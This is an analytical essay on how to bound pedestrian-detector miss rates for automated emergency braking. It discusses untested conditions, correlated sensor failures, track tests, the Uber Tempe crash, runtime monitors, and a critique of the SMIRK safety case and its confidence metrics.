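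The two datasets differ in location as well as weather. BDD100K comes from the United States and ACDC from Switzerland, and a change of location can matter by itself. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) describes sharp falls in accuracy when traffic surveillance detectors move to a city with different road layouts and camera viewpoints. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets name and divide their categories differently, so a sensible detection can count as an error. Mahin and colleagues used the same four categories in both datasets, which should reduce this problem.

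A comparison within one dataset avoids most of these complications. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set a score threshold on clear days in BDD100K to limit misses to 20%. The same threshold gave miss rates of 28% to 36% at night.

A larger test can't correct for missing conditions. Let ε be the share of pedestrians in operation who appear in conditions that the test data lack. Then:

miss rate in use = (1 − ε) × miss rate in tested conditions + ε × miss rate in missing conditions

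Suppose ε is 2% and the detector finds all of 2,995 independent pedestrians in the tested conditions. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate in those conditions is 0.1%, but the test has no data from the other conditions, where the detector might miss everyone. The bound for operation is therefore 0.98 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%. Testing a thousand times as many pedestrians in the same conditions would only lower this bound to 2.0%. Even if the detector missed only 10% of pedestrians in the untested conditions, the overall miss rate could be 0.3%, three times the tested bound. Reweighting the test results doesn't help either, because none of them come from the untested conditions.

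The developer can collect data in the missing conditions or keep the vehicle out of them. Keeping the vehicle out works only if it can recognise those conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, software that estimated the weather from camera images failed to isolate fog.

Developers also have to know which conditions are missing from the test set. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reviews the published descriptions of eight pedestrian datasets. Three of the datasets include rain, but none is described as including snow or fog. Three include night scenes without recording whether the car's headlights were on low or high beam. A developer who tested a detector on these night scenes could report its recall at night without knowing which headlight setting the result applied to.

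### Detections that come too late

Rain can make a detector less safe even if its recall stays the same, because a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that at 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. A stop sign found 40 metres away counts as a detection in both conditions, but the car has room to stop only if the road is dry.

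Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors on a simulated approach to a stop sign, in 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction. Their criterion requires the five detectors' average score to reach 0.75 before the car comes within stopping distance and not to fall below it afterward, because a later drop could make the car release its brakes. Fog and low light affected the detectors most, and a smaller set of tests with a real vehicle also showed degraded perception. The simulated tests used the dry-road stopping distance even in rain, so the criterion is too lenient for wet roads.

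A driver can intervene when the detector misses an object, but handing over control takes time. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, and up to 8 seconds when a system disengages. At 30 mph, a car travels 107 metres in 8 seconds.

The driver may also miss the same people as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100. If these misses were independent, both would miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000. But if most of the detector's misses are people in dark clothing at night, the driver might miss one in five of the people the detector misses. Both would then miss 1 pedestrian in 5,000, twenty times as many. A driver who has learned to rely on the system may miss even more.

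### Two sensors that miss the same pedestrian

Adding a second sensor seems to reduce the amount of test data a developer needs. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 1 million (1,000 × 1,000). To show that rate by testing the pair together, a developer would need about 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss. Testing each sensor separately would take only about 3,700 pedestrians without a miss, even with the 5% error probability divided between the two tests.

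Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, show how quickly correlation removes this advantage. For two sensors with the same small miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses:

probability that both miss ≈ ρ × p + p²

For p = 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| ρ | Pedestrians missed by both | Compared with independence |
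|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 in a million | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 101 in a million | about 100 times |
| 0.6 | 601 in a million | about 600 times |

As with two frames of the same pedestrian, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance of a second miss given a first. If ρ is 0.01, the laser scanner finds about 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses, but both sensors miss the same pedestrian 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

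Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of small image classifiers were correlated. Two networks with the same design, training data and method of setting the initial weights had correlations of 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.73 on small photographs. Changing all three reduced these only to 0.58 and 0.65. Using different training data reduced the correlation most. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

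These experiments are a reason for caution about using several networks on the same image, but they don't give a value of ρ for real vehicles. The networks were wrong on about 10% of the letters and a third of the photographs, far more often than a detector in a braking system should be. The misses of a camera and a laser scanner are probably less correlated than those of networks given the same image, although heavy rain can affect both sensors.

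Gottschalk and colleagues start from at least 250 million km of driving per fatal accident in Germany and assume one labelled frame for every 10 metres. They multiply the number of frames by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 because people may expect more safety from machines than from drivers, and by 2 because perception should cause at most half of the accidents. Testing a single perception system directly would then take 1.5 trillion frames without a failure. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent systems would need 52 million frames in total, but two systems with a correlation of 0.01 would need about 37 billion.

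Several of these inputs are rough assumptions, as Gottschalk and colleagues say, but the problem with correlation doesn't depend on them, because proving that correlation is low also takes data. To show with 95% confidence that the laser scanner misses at most 1% of the pedestrians the camera misses, a developer needs 299 pedestrians that the camera misses, and the laser scanner must detect all of them. A camera that misses 1 in 1,000 produces 299 misses in about 299,000 pedestrians. The result would support a joint miss rate of about 1 in 100,000, and testing the pair directly for that rate would take about as many pedestrians. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

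In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues studied three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, so the system fails if two are wrong at once. The target for the system was one error in 10 million hours. If the sensors failed independently, each could make an error every 20 hours and the system would still meet the target, so a test of 40 hours without an error would be enough. If they always failed together, the test would take 19.2 million hours, the same as for one sensor. With a correlation of 0.0001, it would take up to 5,900 hours. Berk and colleagues consider this feasible but expect proving such a low correlation to require more driving.

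The 40-hour figure also depends on how long errors last. The calculation is based on errors that last one measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds, so two errors must coincide within that time. If each sensor made an error every 20 hours and each error lasted 5 seconds, two of the three would be wrong together about twice in 100,000 hours, which is about 200 times the target rate even though the sensors fail independently.

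How the software combines the sensors also matters. If the car brakes only when the camera and the laser scanner agree, it will have fewer false alarms but can miss up to 2 pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with one sensor. Berk and colleagues distinguish redundant sensors from complementary ones, which can't replace each other, such as a camera that classifies an object and a radar that locates it.

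### Track tests, crash statistics and an investigation

Testing a whole car avoids having to model how its parts interact. Hsu analysed track tests of 11 cars from model year 2020. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration supervised the tests. Each car approached, at 40 km/h, an adult mannequin that was crossing the road, standing facing away or walking ahead of the car. The testers recorded whether the car gave a collision warning. The table gives the combined results of the runs for all the cars and for three of them.

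| Light | All 11 cars | Car 6 | Car 8 | Car 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 174 of 190 (92%) | 18 of 19 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Night, high beam | 159 of 191 (83%) | 5 of 13 | 5 of 17 | 19 of 20 |
| Night, low beam | 102 of 152 (67%) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 20 of 20 |

Cars 6 and 8 warned almost every time by day but never on low beam, and the pedestrian datasets don't distinguish these conditions. Eleven runs without a warning are enough to reveal a weakness this serious, since the 95% upper bound on the chance of a warning is only 24%. Showing that a car is good takes many more runs. Car 1 warned in all 54 of its runs, but even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.4%. Because the runs repeated the same test with one mannequin on one track, they are closer to a few independent samples than to 54.

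Some warnings came too late to help. On low beam, car 11 warned in 7 of 13 runs, but on average less than 0.4 seconds before a collision. At 40 km/h, that is about 4 metres, while braking takes about 8.5 metres on dry asphalt even without reaction time. A count of detections would include these runs as successes.

A missing warning also doesn't prove that the detector missed the mannequin. Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian in 19 runs, in any light, but it warned in 15 of 19 runs when the pedestrian was standing or walking ahead. Its detector may have trouble with people in profile, or its software may have found the person and predicted no collision. Only the car's internal recordings could show which happened.

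Crash statistics cover real pedestrians and drivers. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without pedestrian braking and found that the systems were associated with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. The result for dark roads fits the low-beam track tests. A 27% reduction doesn't imply a recall of 27%, because drivers already avoid most pedestrians and some crashes happen too suddenly for any braking system.

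In March 2018, an Uber test car whose safety driver was looking at a phone killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had added a delay to limit the effect of false alarms.

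Recall during the vehicle's approach would have been high if the test counted any box around the woman as a detection, and zero if it required the class "pedestrian". Neither score would have shown that the software discarded her earlier positions or delayed the braking. Replaying the approach through the complete software could have shown both.

### Why misses are hard to count in use

When a detector misses a person, the vehicle records that it found nobody, just as it does on an empty road. A false alarm is easier to notice because it leaves a box that someone can inspect, and it may make the car brake for no reason.

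Later frames can reveal some misses. If the detector finds a pedestrian 20 metres away, software can trace the person back through the recording and mark the earlier frames in which the detector missed them. This method cannot reveal the most dangerous misses, in which the detector never finds the pedestrian.

A second sensor can reveal some of the people a camera misses, but only those the second sensor detects. A camera's recall measured against a laser scanner's detections is therefore likely to be too high, as it is with incomplete labels.

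Developers can also run a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes live images while a human or an older version of the software drives, and its output has no effect on the car. If the driver brakes hard and the detector has found nothing ahead, the car saves the recording for someone to examine. This finds dangerous misses efficiently but counts them poorly, because it leaves out every pedestrian for whom the driver didn't need to brake and everyone the driver also missed.

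To estimate recall, the developer has to choose recordings at random, whether or not anything seemed to go wrong, and have people label them. Their advantage over an ordinary test set is that they come from actual use, with its mix of roads, weather and people. The bounds on the miss rate then apply to actual use, provided the usual requirements about independence and label errors are met. Silent running still can't show how the car would behave with the new detector in control, because different braking would change the car's position and therefore the images that follow.

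### Monitors that predict misses

A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether the detector is likely to be wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in an image. It compares the detector's internal signals with those from DINO, a general-purpose image model trained on unlabelled images. The monitor rejects an image if the two don't match in the way they did on training images where the detector found everyone.

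They tested the monitor on 2,693 COCO images with 10,777 marked people. They had set it to wrongly reject 5% of the validation images in which the detector had found everyone. Recall was 84.5% among the images it accepted, compared with 64.3% for all images. Methods that only detect unfamiliar inputs raised recall to only 65.1% to 65.5%. Most misses in ordinary photographs apparently occur in images that don't look unusual.

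The gain was smaller where operation might differ from the training data. Recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4% on images of bad weather, and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across six unfamiliar kinds of image. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results contradict this.

A monitor that rejects images can raise recall among the accepted ones by rejecting crowds, without finding any of the people the detector missed. Suppose 90 images show one person each and the detector finds all of them, while 10 images show ten people each and it finds half. Recall is 140/190 = 74%. If the monitor rejects the ten crowded images, recall rises to 100%, but those images contain more than half of the people. Their safety depends on what the vehicle does after a rejection. Slowing down may protect them, while continuing with the last known positions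 may not.

Dario and colleagues also counted how many images their monitors rejected when the detector was right. Their runway detector had a recall of 78.1% on 2,212 simulated images, and it produced a miss or a false alarm on 20.2% of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position was within the ODD, another looked for unusual brightness, colour or detail, and a third examined the detector's internal signals. Together they rejected about half of the images with detector errors, but also about 39% of those without. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

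| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of accepted images with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Signals inside the detector | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the last column at 20.2%. Most of the reduction in accepted errors therefore comes from accepting fewer images, so halving them is a much smaller improvement than it sounds. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

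The monitors did better on some artificially damaged images. In heavy simulated fog, the check of image properties reduced accepted errors from 29.3% to 1.2% of all images, but it rejected 95% of the images to do so. Under heavy noise, 81.6% of images contained an error, and the monitor inside the detector caught only about 6% of those. This monitor depends on signals that the noise disrupts, so it tends to fail when the detector does.

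A safety case that relies on a monitor has to show what share of the detector's misses the monitor catches, and testing this requires a sample of misses. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of them, a developer needs 29 independent misses, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting that many takes about 29,000 pedestrians. Producing misses artificially, for example by adding noise, is quicker, but a monitor that recognises noise may not recognise the misses that occur in normal driving.

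### What a software update does to old counts

After an update, the old count describes a detector that is no longer in use. Retraining may improve overall recall but make the detector miss some pedestrians whom the previous version found. Even if the detector stays the same, a new tracker can change how many encounters the system misses without changing the recall per frame, and moving the camera changes every image.

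Updates weaken crash records more than other evidence because crash records take so long to build up. If a fleet drives 10 million miles between updates without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the US average. A company can combine the mileage of several versions only if it has reason to believe that no update made the driving more dangerous.

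Replaying old recordings through the new version can show whether it still finds the same objects, provided that the developers haven't used those recordings to improve it. The two versions can also run on new recordings that nobody has labelled, because:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of objects that the old version finds and the new one misses

Suppose the old version's miss rate has an upper bound of 0.1%. If the new version finds all of 300,000 independent objects that the old version finds, its upper bound is only 0.001 percentage points higher, at 0.101%, with at least 90% confidence. People need to inspect only the boxes that the new version drops, since some will be false alarms that it was right to remove. The new bound also depends on the old bound's assumptions. If the old test left out pedestrians lit by low-beam headlights, and the old version misses them, the comparison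 won't show whether the new version misses them too.

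## How published safety cases use recall

Few safety cases for braking systems that use machine learning are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that Swedish researchers and companies built to try out the AMLAS method of Hawkins and colleagues. The code and images are also public. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

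SMIRK first uses radar to detect any object that the car would hit within four seconds. If there is one, a YOLOv5 detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A filter checks whether the part of the image inside the detector's bounding box resembles the training data. The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A badly rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar object. If the object passes the filter and a few simple plausibility rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

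### Where the requirements come from

Three of SMIRK's requirements concern missed pedestrians:

- The system must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.

The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues give it as an example of a performance requirement without deriving it. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and system tests, but such tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93% but not that 93% is safe enough. They credit earlier research for the idea of a separate limit on misses, and the 7% appears to be just 100% minus 93%.

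The 50 metres and the five-frame rule seem to come from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They assume that a car braking comfortably on a damp road slows by about 20 km/h per second, and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and travel only 25 metres while braking. The other 25 metres may allow for 1.5 seconds before the brakes act, or may come from an arithmetic error that ignores the car slowing down. SMIRK has the same 50-metre limit, although its ODD allows 70 km/h.

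Gauerhof and colleagues allow one miss in five frames because the software that receives the boxes ignores changes lasting a single frame. Their camera takes 30 frames per second and SMIRK's takes 10, so under the same rule SMIRK can lose a pedestrian for three times as long. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the rule themselves. Their detector had a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and they concluded that their public dataset didn't meet their data requirements.

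None of these numbers comes from an accident rate. The guidance recommends stating how much risk is acceptable, for example by comparison with an existing system. SMIRK's top-level requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, allows no failures. The next level down allows 7% failures, and no calculation connects the two requirements.

A limit of 7% could still be reasonable, because SMIRK assists a driver who is also supposed to brake. If drivers fail to brake for one pedestrian per million km, and the target is at most one collision per 10 million km, the system could miss 10% of those pedestrians. If the target were one collision per 100 million km, it could miss only 1%. The developers would also have to convert missed frames into missed encounters, as the ISCaP template does.

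### What the two result columns count

SMIRK's best-known results come from the "internal test data", which the developers used to check their model. The paper gives one column for the detector alone and another for the detector followed by the filter:

| | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | 101,320 of 105,588 (96.0%) | 101,300 of 105,588 (95.9%) |
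| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 173 of 61,845 (0.28%) | 193 of 61,845 (0.31%) |

The second column matters more for safety, because SMIRK doesn't brake for a pedestrian the filter rejects. The filter rejected 20 pedestrians the detector had found.

The published miss rate of 0.31% within 50 metres and recall of 95.9% within 80 metres were both calculated by dividing by the number of images, including some without a pedestrian. Dividing by the number of pedestrians instead gives a miss rate of 193/(57,857 + 193) = 0.33% within 50 metres and recall of 101,300/101,493 = 99.8% within 80 metres. The published recall is lower because even a perfect system would score only 96.1% when the denominator includes images without a pedestrian.

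The misses were also concentrated at the edge of the image. Pedestrians whose boxes touched the edge, usually because they were entering or leaving the camera's view, accounted for 185 of the 212 misses but appeared in only 778 of the 139,526 images at all distances. SMIRK missed 24% of these pedestrians, more than three times the 7% limit. Some were leaving the road and in no danger, but others may have been stepping towards it.

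### How many scenes lie behind 61,845 images

If every image were an independent draw, 193 misses in 61,845 images would give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.35%. Using only the 58,050 images with a pedestrian raises it to 0.37%. Both bounds are about a twentieth of the limit.

The images come from far fewer scenes. A script moved each human figure through 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting point, and the simulated camera took ten images per second. The internal test data contain two figures, a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes, giving 1,232 sequences with a pedestrian, of about 110 images each. Judging by the scripted distances, the pedestrian comes within 50 metres in roughly 700 of these sequences. If each of those counted as a single unit, a miss rate of 0.33% would correspond to two or three misses in 700, and the upper bound would be about 1%,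 still well below 7%.

However, the sequences form a grid in which every combination counts equally, whether or not it would be common on a real road, so they aren't a random sample of any population. Borg and colleagues say that little except the clouds varies beyond what the scripts specify. The car also stands still in all these images, so few of the pedestrians are within four seconds of a collision, which is when the requirements apply.

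The count covers nearly every case of these two figures on this simulated road, and it is good evidence that SMIRK rarely misses them in single images. The relevant sample size for any other pedestrian is the number of figures, which is two.

### The separate verification

The project then tested SMIRK on verification data with three new figures. The engineers who ran this test had not helped develop the model, and nobody had used the data for development. This careful design protects against both leakage and repeated use of the test set.

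Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed 165 of 87,012 pedestrians (0.19%), slightly fewer than before. With the filter, SMIRK missed 2,927 (3.4%), about ten times the rate on the internal test data. Borg and colleagues again divide by all images, so they report 3.2%, and they conclude that SMIRK meets the requirement.

The counts for each figure show where the extra misses come from. They cover all distances:

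| Figure | Test data | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, casual clothes | Internal | 67,570 | 91 | 102 |
| Man, business-casual clothes | Internal | 67,569 | 99 | 109 |
| Woman, business clothes | Verification | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | Verification | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | Verification | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Nearly all the misses of the child occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements, while the misses of the construction worker occurred close to the car. The detector found the construction worker more reliably than any other figure, but the filter rejected 2,546 of those detections, probably because nobody in the training data wore similar clothes.

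All of the filter's rejections in the verification data happened within 50 metres, where each figure appears in about 29,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in about 9% of images at that range, which is above the 7% limit. This failure doesn't show in the 3.4% average because the other two figures were much easier to detect. Borg and colleagues check the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but within 50 metres the complete system does clearly worse on the construction worker. People working on the road are also among those most likely to be in a car's path on a country road.

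The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The project rated this hazard as nearly impossible for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses. On the verification data within 80 metres, the filter reduced false alarms from 330 to 23 but added 2,762 misses. Some of the 330 false alarms were poorly fitting boxes around the child, and braking would have been right in those cases.

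SMIRK's design also permanently treats an object as unfamiliar once the filter has rejected it, so one rejected frame can cancel braking for the whole encounter. In roughly 350 of the 616 construction worker sequences, the worker comes within 50 metres. The 2,546 rejected images could come from a few dozen of those sequences or from most of them, and a count of images can't show which.

In 3,499 of 152,090 five-frame sequences (2.3%), SMIRK with the filter missed a pedestrian in two or more frames. The paper's results tables list this as a pass against a limit of 3%, but the written five-frame rule requires 99% of sequences to succeed, so SMIRK fails it.

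### Tests of the complete brake

The project also ran the whole system, with a moving car, in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. These were chosen from 2,430 combinations of settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked in all 25, so all would be successes in a count of misses. But the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, because the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. The car had slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second in one case and had barely slowed from 16 in the other.

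These tests are more relevant than the image counts because each is a complete encounter, but there are few of them. If they were independent random draws, 25 encounters without a miss would give an upper bound of 11% on the share of encounters missed. Only four involved the construction worker, and the bound for those is 53%. SMIRK also passed repeats with all settings varied by up to 10%, but these are too similar to the originals to count as new encounters.

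### Where doubt enters the argument

SMIRK's argument follows the AMLAS patterns, which divide a claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Even if that evidence is sound, it may not justify the claim.

A 2019 paper by Burton and others, on which Herd and Burton build, describes a safety claim as a contract. Whenever stated assumptions about the input hold, the model's output must satisfy a stated guarantee. Because no model is perfect, the contract has to hold only with a high enough probability across the ODD. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the argument relies on an approximation:

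share of test inputs on which the model has a measurable property ≈ probability that it meets the guarantee in operation

The SMIRK safety case uses detection with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 as a proxy for timely braking, and a scripted grid of test scenarios as a proxy for the mix of conditions in operation. A confidence interval for the measured recall doesn't account for the error that either proxy introduces.

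A developer can deal with this by writing a second argument about how far to trust the first. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a 2011 version that attaches such an argument to each inference and each item of context or evidence. The developer gives reasons to believe it, lists the remaining doubts, and explains why they are too small to matter. For SMIRK's verification counts, the reasons would include the independent engineers and the new figures, and the doubts would include the stationary car and the small number of figures. The developer would struggle to explain why a 9% miss rate for construction workers is too small to matter.

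### Lowering a recall of 98% to 95%

Herd and Burton try to put such doubts into numbers. Their example is the network that recognised 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a recall of 98%. They use subjective logic, which describes an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1. For r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. So far, this is the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, written in different notation. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* presents the same example for a general audience. It takes the lower end of the 95% interval and reduces the recall estimate to 96%.

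Herd and Burton next account for calibration, meaning how well the network's scores match its actual chance of being right. They measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score and the correct answer. A network that is always right and fully certain has a Brier score of 0, and this network's is 0.004. They convert this value into a second opinion, about whether to trust the first, with a belief of 0.995. They then multiply the first opinion's belief and disbelief by 0.995 and add the amount this removes to its uncertainty.

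That small multiplication raises uncertainty from 0.004 to about 0.009, which corresponds to only about 225 signs instead of 480. Fraunhofer IKS therefore reduces recall again, to about 95%. Using the same counts, Herd and Burton reduce it to 94%, because the intervals they label as 95% match 99% intervals.

The reduction from 98% to 96% is sound if the 480 images are independent. If they came from video with 30 images of each sign, for example, they would show only 16 signs, and the interval should be much wider. The network only classifies signs, so its recall excludes signs that an earlier detector misses.

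The reduction from 96% to 95% is harder to justify. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications and so bias recall, but the ten misclassified signs are already in the count, and the other 470 were recognised whatever their scores. If another network recognised the same 470 signs with a score of 0.55 each and gave the ten it missed 0.45, its recall would still be 98%, but its Brier score would be about 0.2. Under the same formulas, its 480 results would count as only about seven, and its cautious recall would be 62%.

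Scores that low might be a good reason for concern, since small changes in the images could turn many detections into misses. The formula can't determine how many signs the network would miss, but testing it on changed images can.

Herd and Burton print an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the opinion about calibration, but their formula gives 2/482 = 0.004. Using 0.004 would reduce the lower end of the result's 95% interval from 95% to 94%.

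They also consider data coverage, the share of the ODD's combinations of conditions that appear in the data. They try values from 99.999% down to 90% rather than measuring it. At 99% coverage, the cautious recall falls from 94% to 91%, and at 90% it falls to 70%. Missing conditions probably deserve this much weight, but the 70% has no clear meaning because the method counts combinations without considering how often each occurs. If the missing combinations made up 10% of operation and the network missed every sign in them, recall would be about 0.9 × 94% = 85%. If they made up half of operation, recall could be as low as 47%, yet the method gives 70% in both cases.

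Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and say researchers still need to check how well the resulting distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. For now, the 96% figure follows statistically from stated assumptions, while the 95% figure also depends on a chosen rule for converting distrust into missing data.

### Can one number express confidence in a safety case?

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, published a year earlier, the same two researchers argue that a safety case needs both numbers and qualitative reasoning. They use a scale with four levels of uncertainty. At the first two, randomness and limited data, a developer can calculate variances and confidence intervals. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete enough. The fourth concerns whether anyone understands how the system and its surroundings work, and here people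 have to rely on judgement because reliable calculation is not possible.

In SMIRK, the number of images determines how precisely the developers know the miss rate for the two pedestrian figures in the internal test data. Calculations on those images could not reveal that a construction worker would be a problem, so someone had to think of including one. Adding more simulated images also cannot show how well simulated pedestrians represent real ones.

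The same paper warns that methods for combining the whole argument into one score need reliable confidence values for each part, so their results are subjective too. Someone has to turn a judgement such as "the simulator is fairly realistic" into 0.9 or 0.8, and the final score doesn't show which inputs were guesses.

Some confidence scores aren't probabilities. Herd and Burton describe a method of scoring confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and counting how many the developer has ruled out. Ruling out three of five gives a confidence of "3/5", but this doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true, since one of the two remaining reasons might be enough to invalidate it.

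A score can still be useful inside a project, for example to find which doubt lowers it most and should be tested next. It is weaker as evidence for a regulator, because a high score for the statistics can offset a low one for the realism of the data. Keeping the statistical bound separate from the reasons for trusting it makes the weakest part of the argument easier to see.

### A better-stated claim for SMIRK

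The published claim is that SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, with observed rates of 0.31% and 3.2%. The same evidence supports a claim like this:

In verification images that the developers had not used, SMIRK's detector (score threshold 0.448) and filter missed 2,927 of 87,012 simulated pedestrians within 50 metres, or 3.4%. A pedestrian counts as missed if no accepted box matches them with an IoU of at least 0.5. The images come from 616 scripted sequences for each of three human figures, recorded from a stationary car on an empty country road in clear daylight. The miss rate was about 9% for a construction worker, 0.9% for a child and at most 0.3% for a woman in business clothes. For claims about other pedestrians, the independent unit is the figure, not the image. Of the five figures tested that were not in the training data, one exceeded the 7% limit on the miss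 rate, so the 95% upper bound on the share of figures that would exceed it is 66%. This bound assumes that the five were drawn independently from the pedestrians SMIRK will meet, which is doubtful because the developers selected them from a simulator's catalogue. The results do not apply to real roads, other weather, darkness, or people sitting or lying down. The miss rates are per image, not per encounter, and the 7% limit does not come from an accident target. SMIRK does not meet the limit for construction workers and should not operate where they may be present until the filter has been corrected and tested on new figures.
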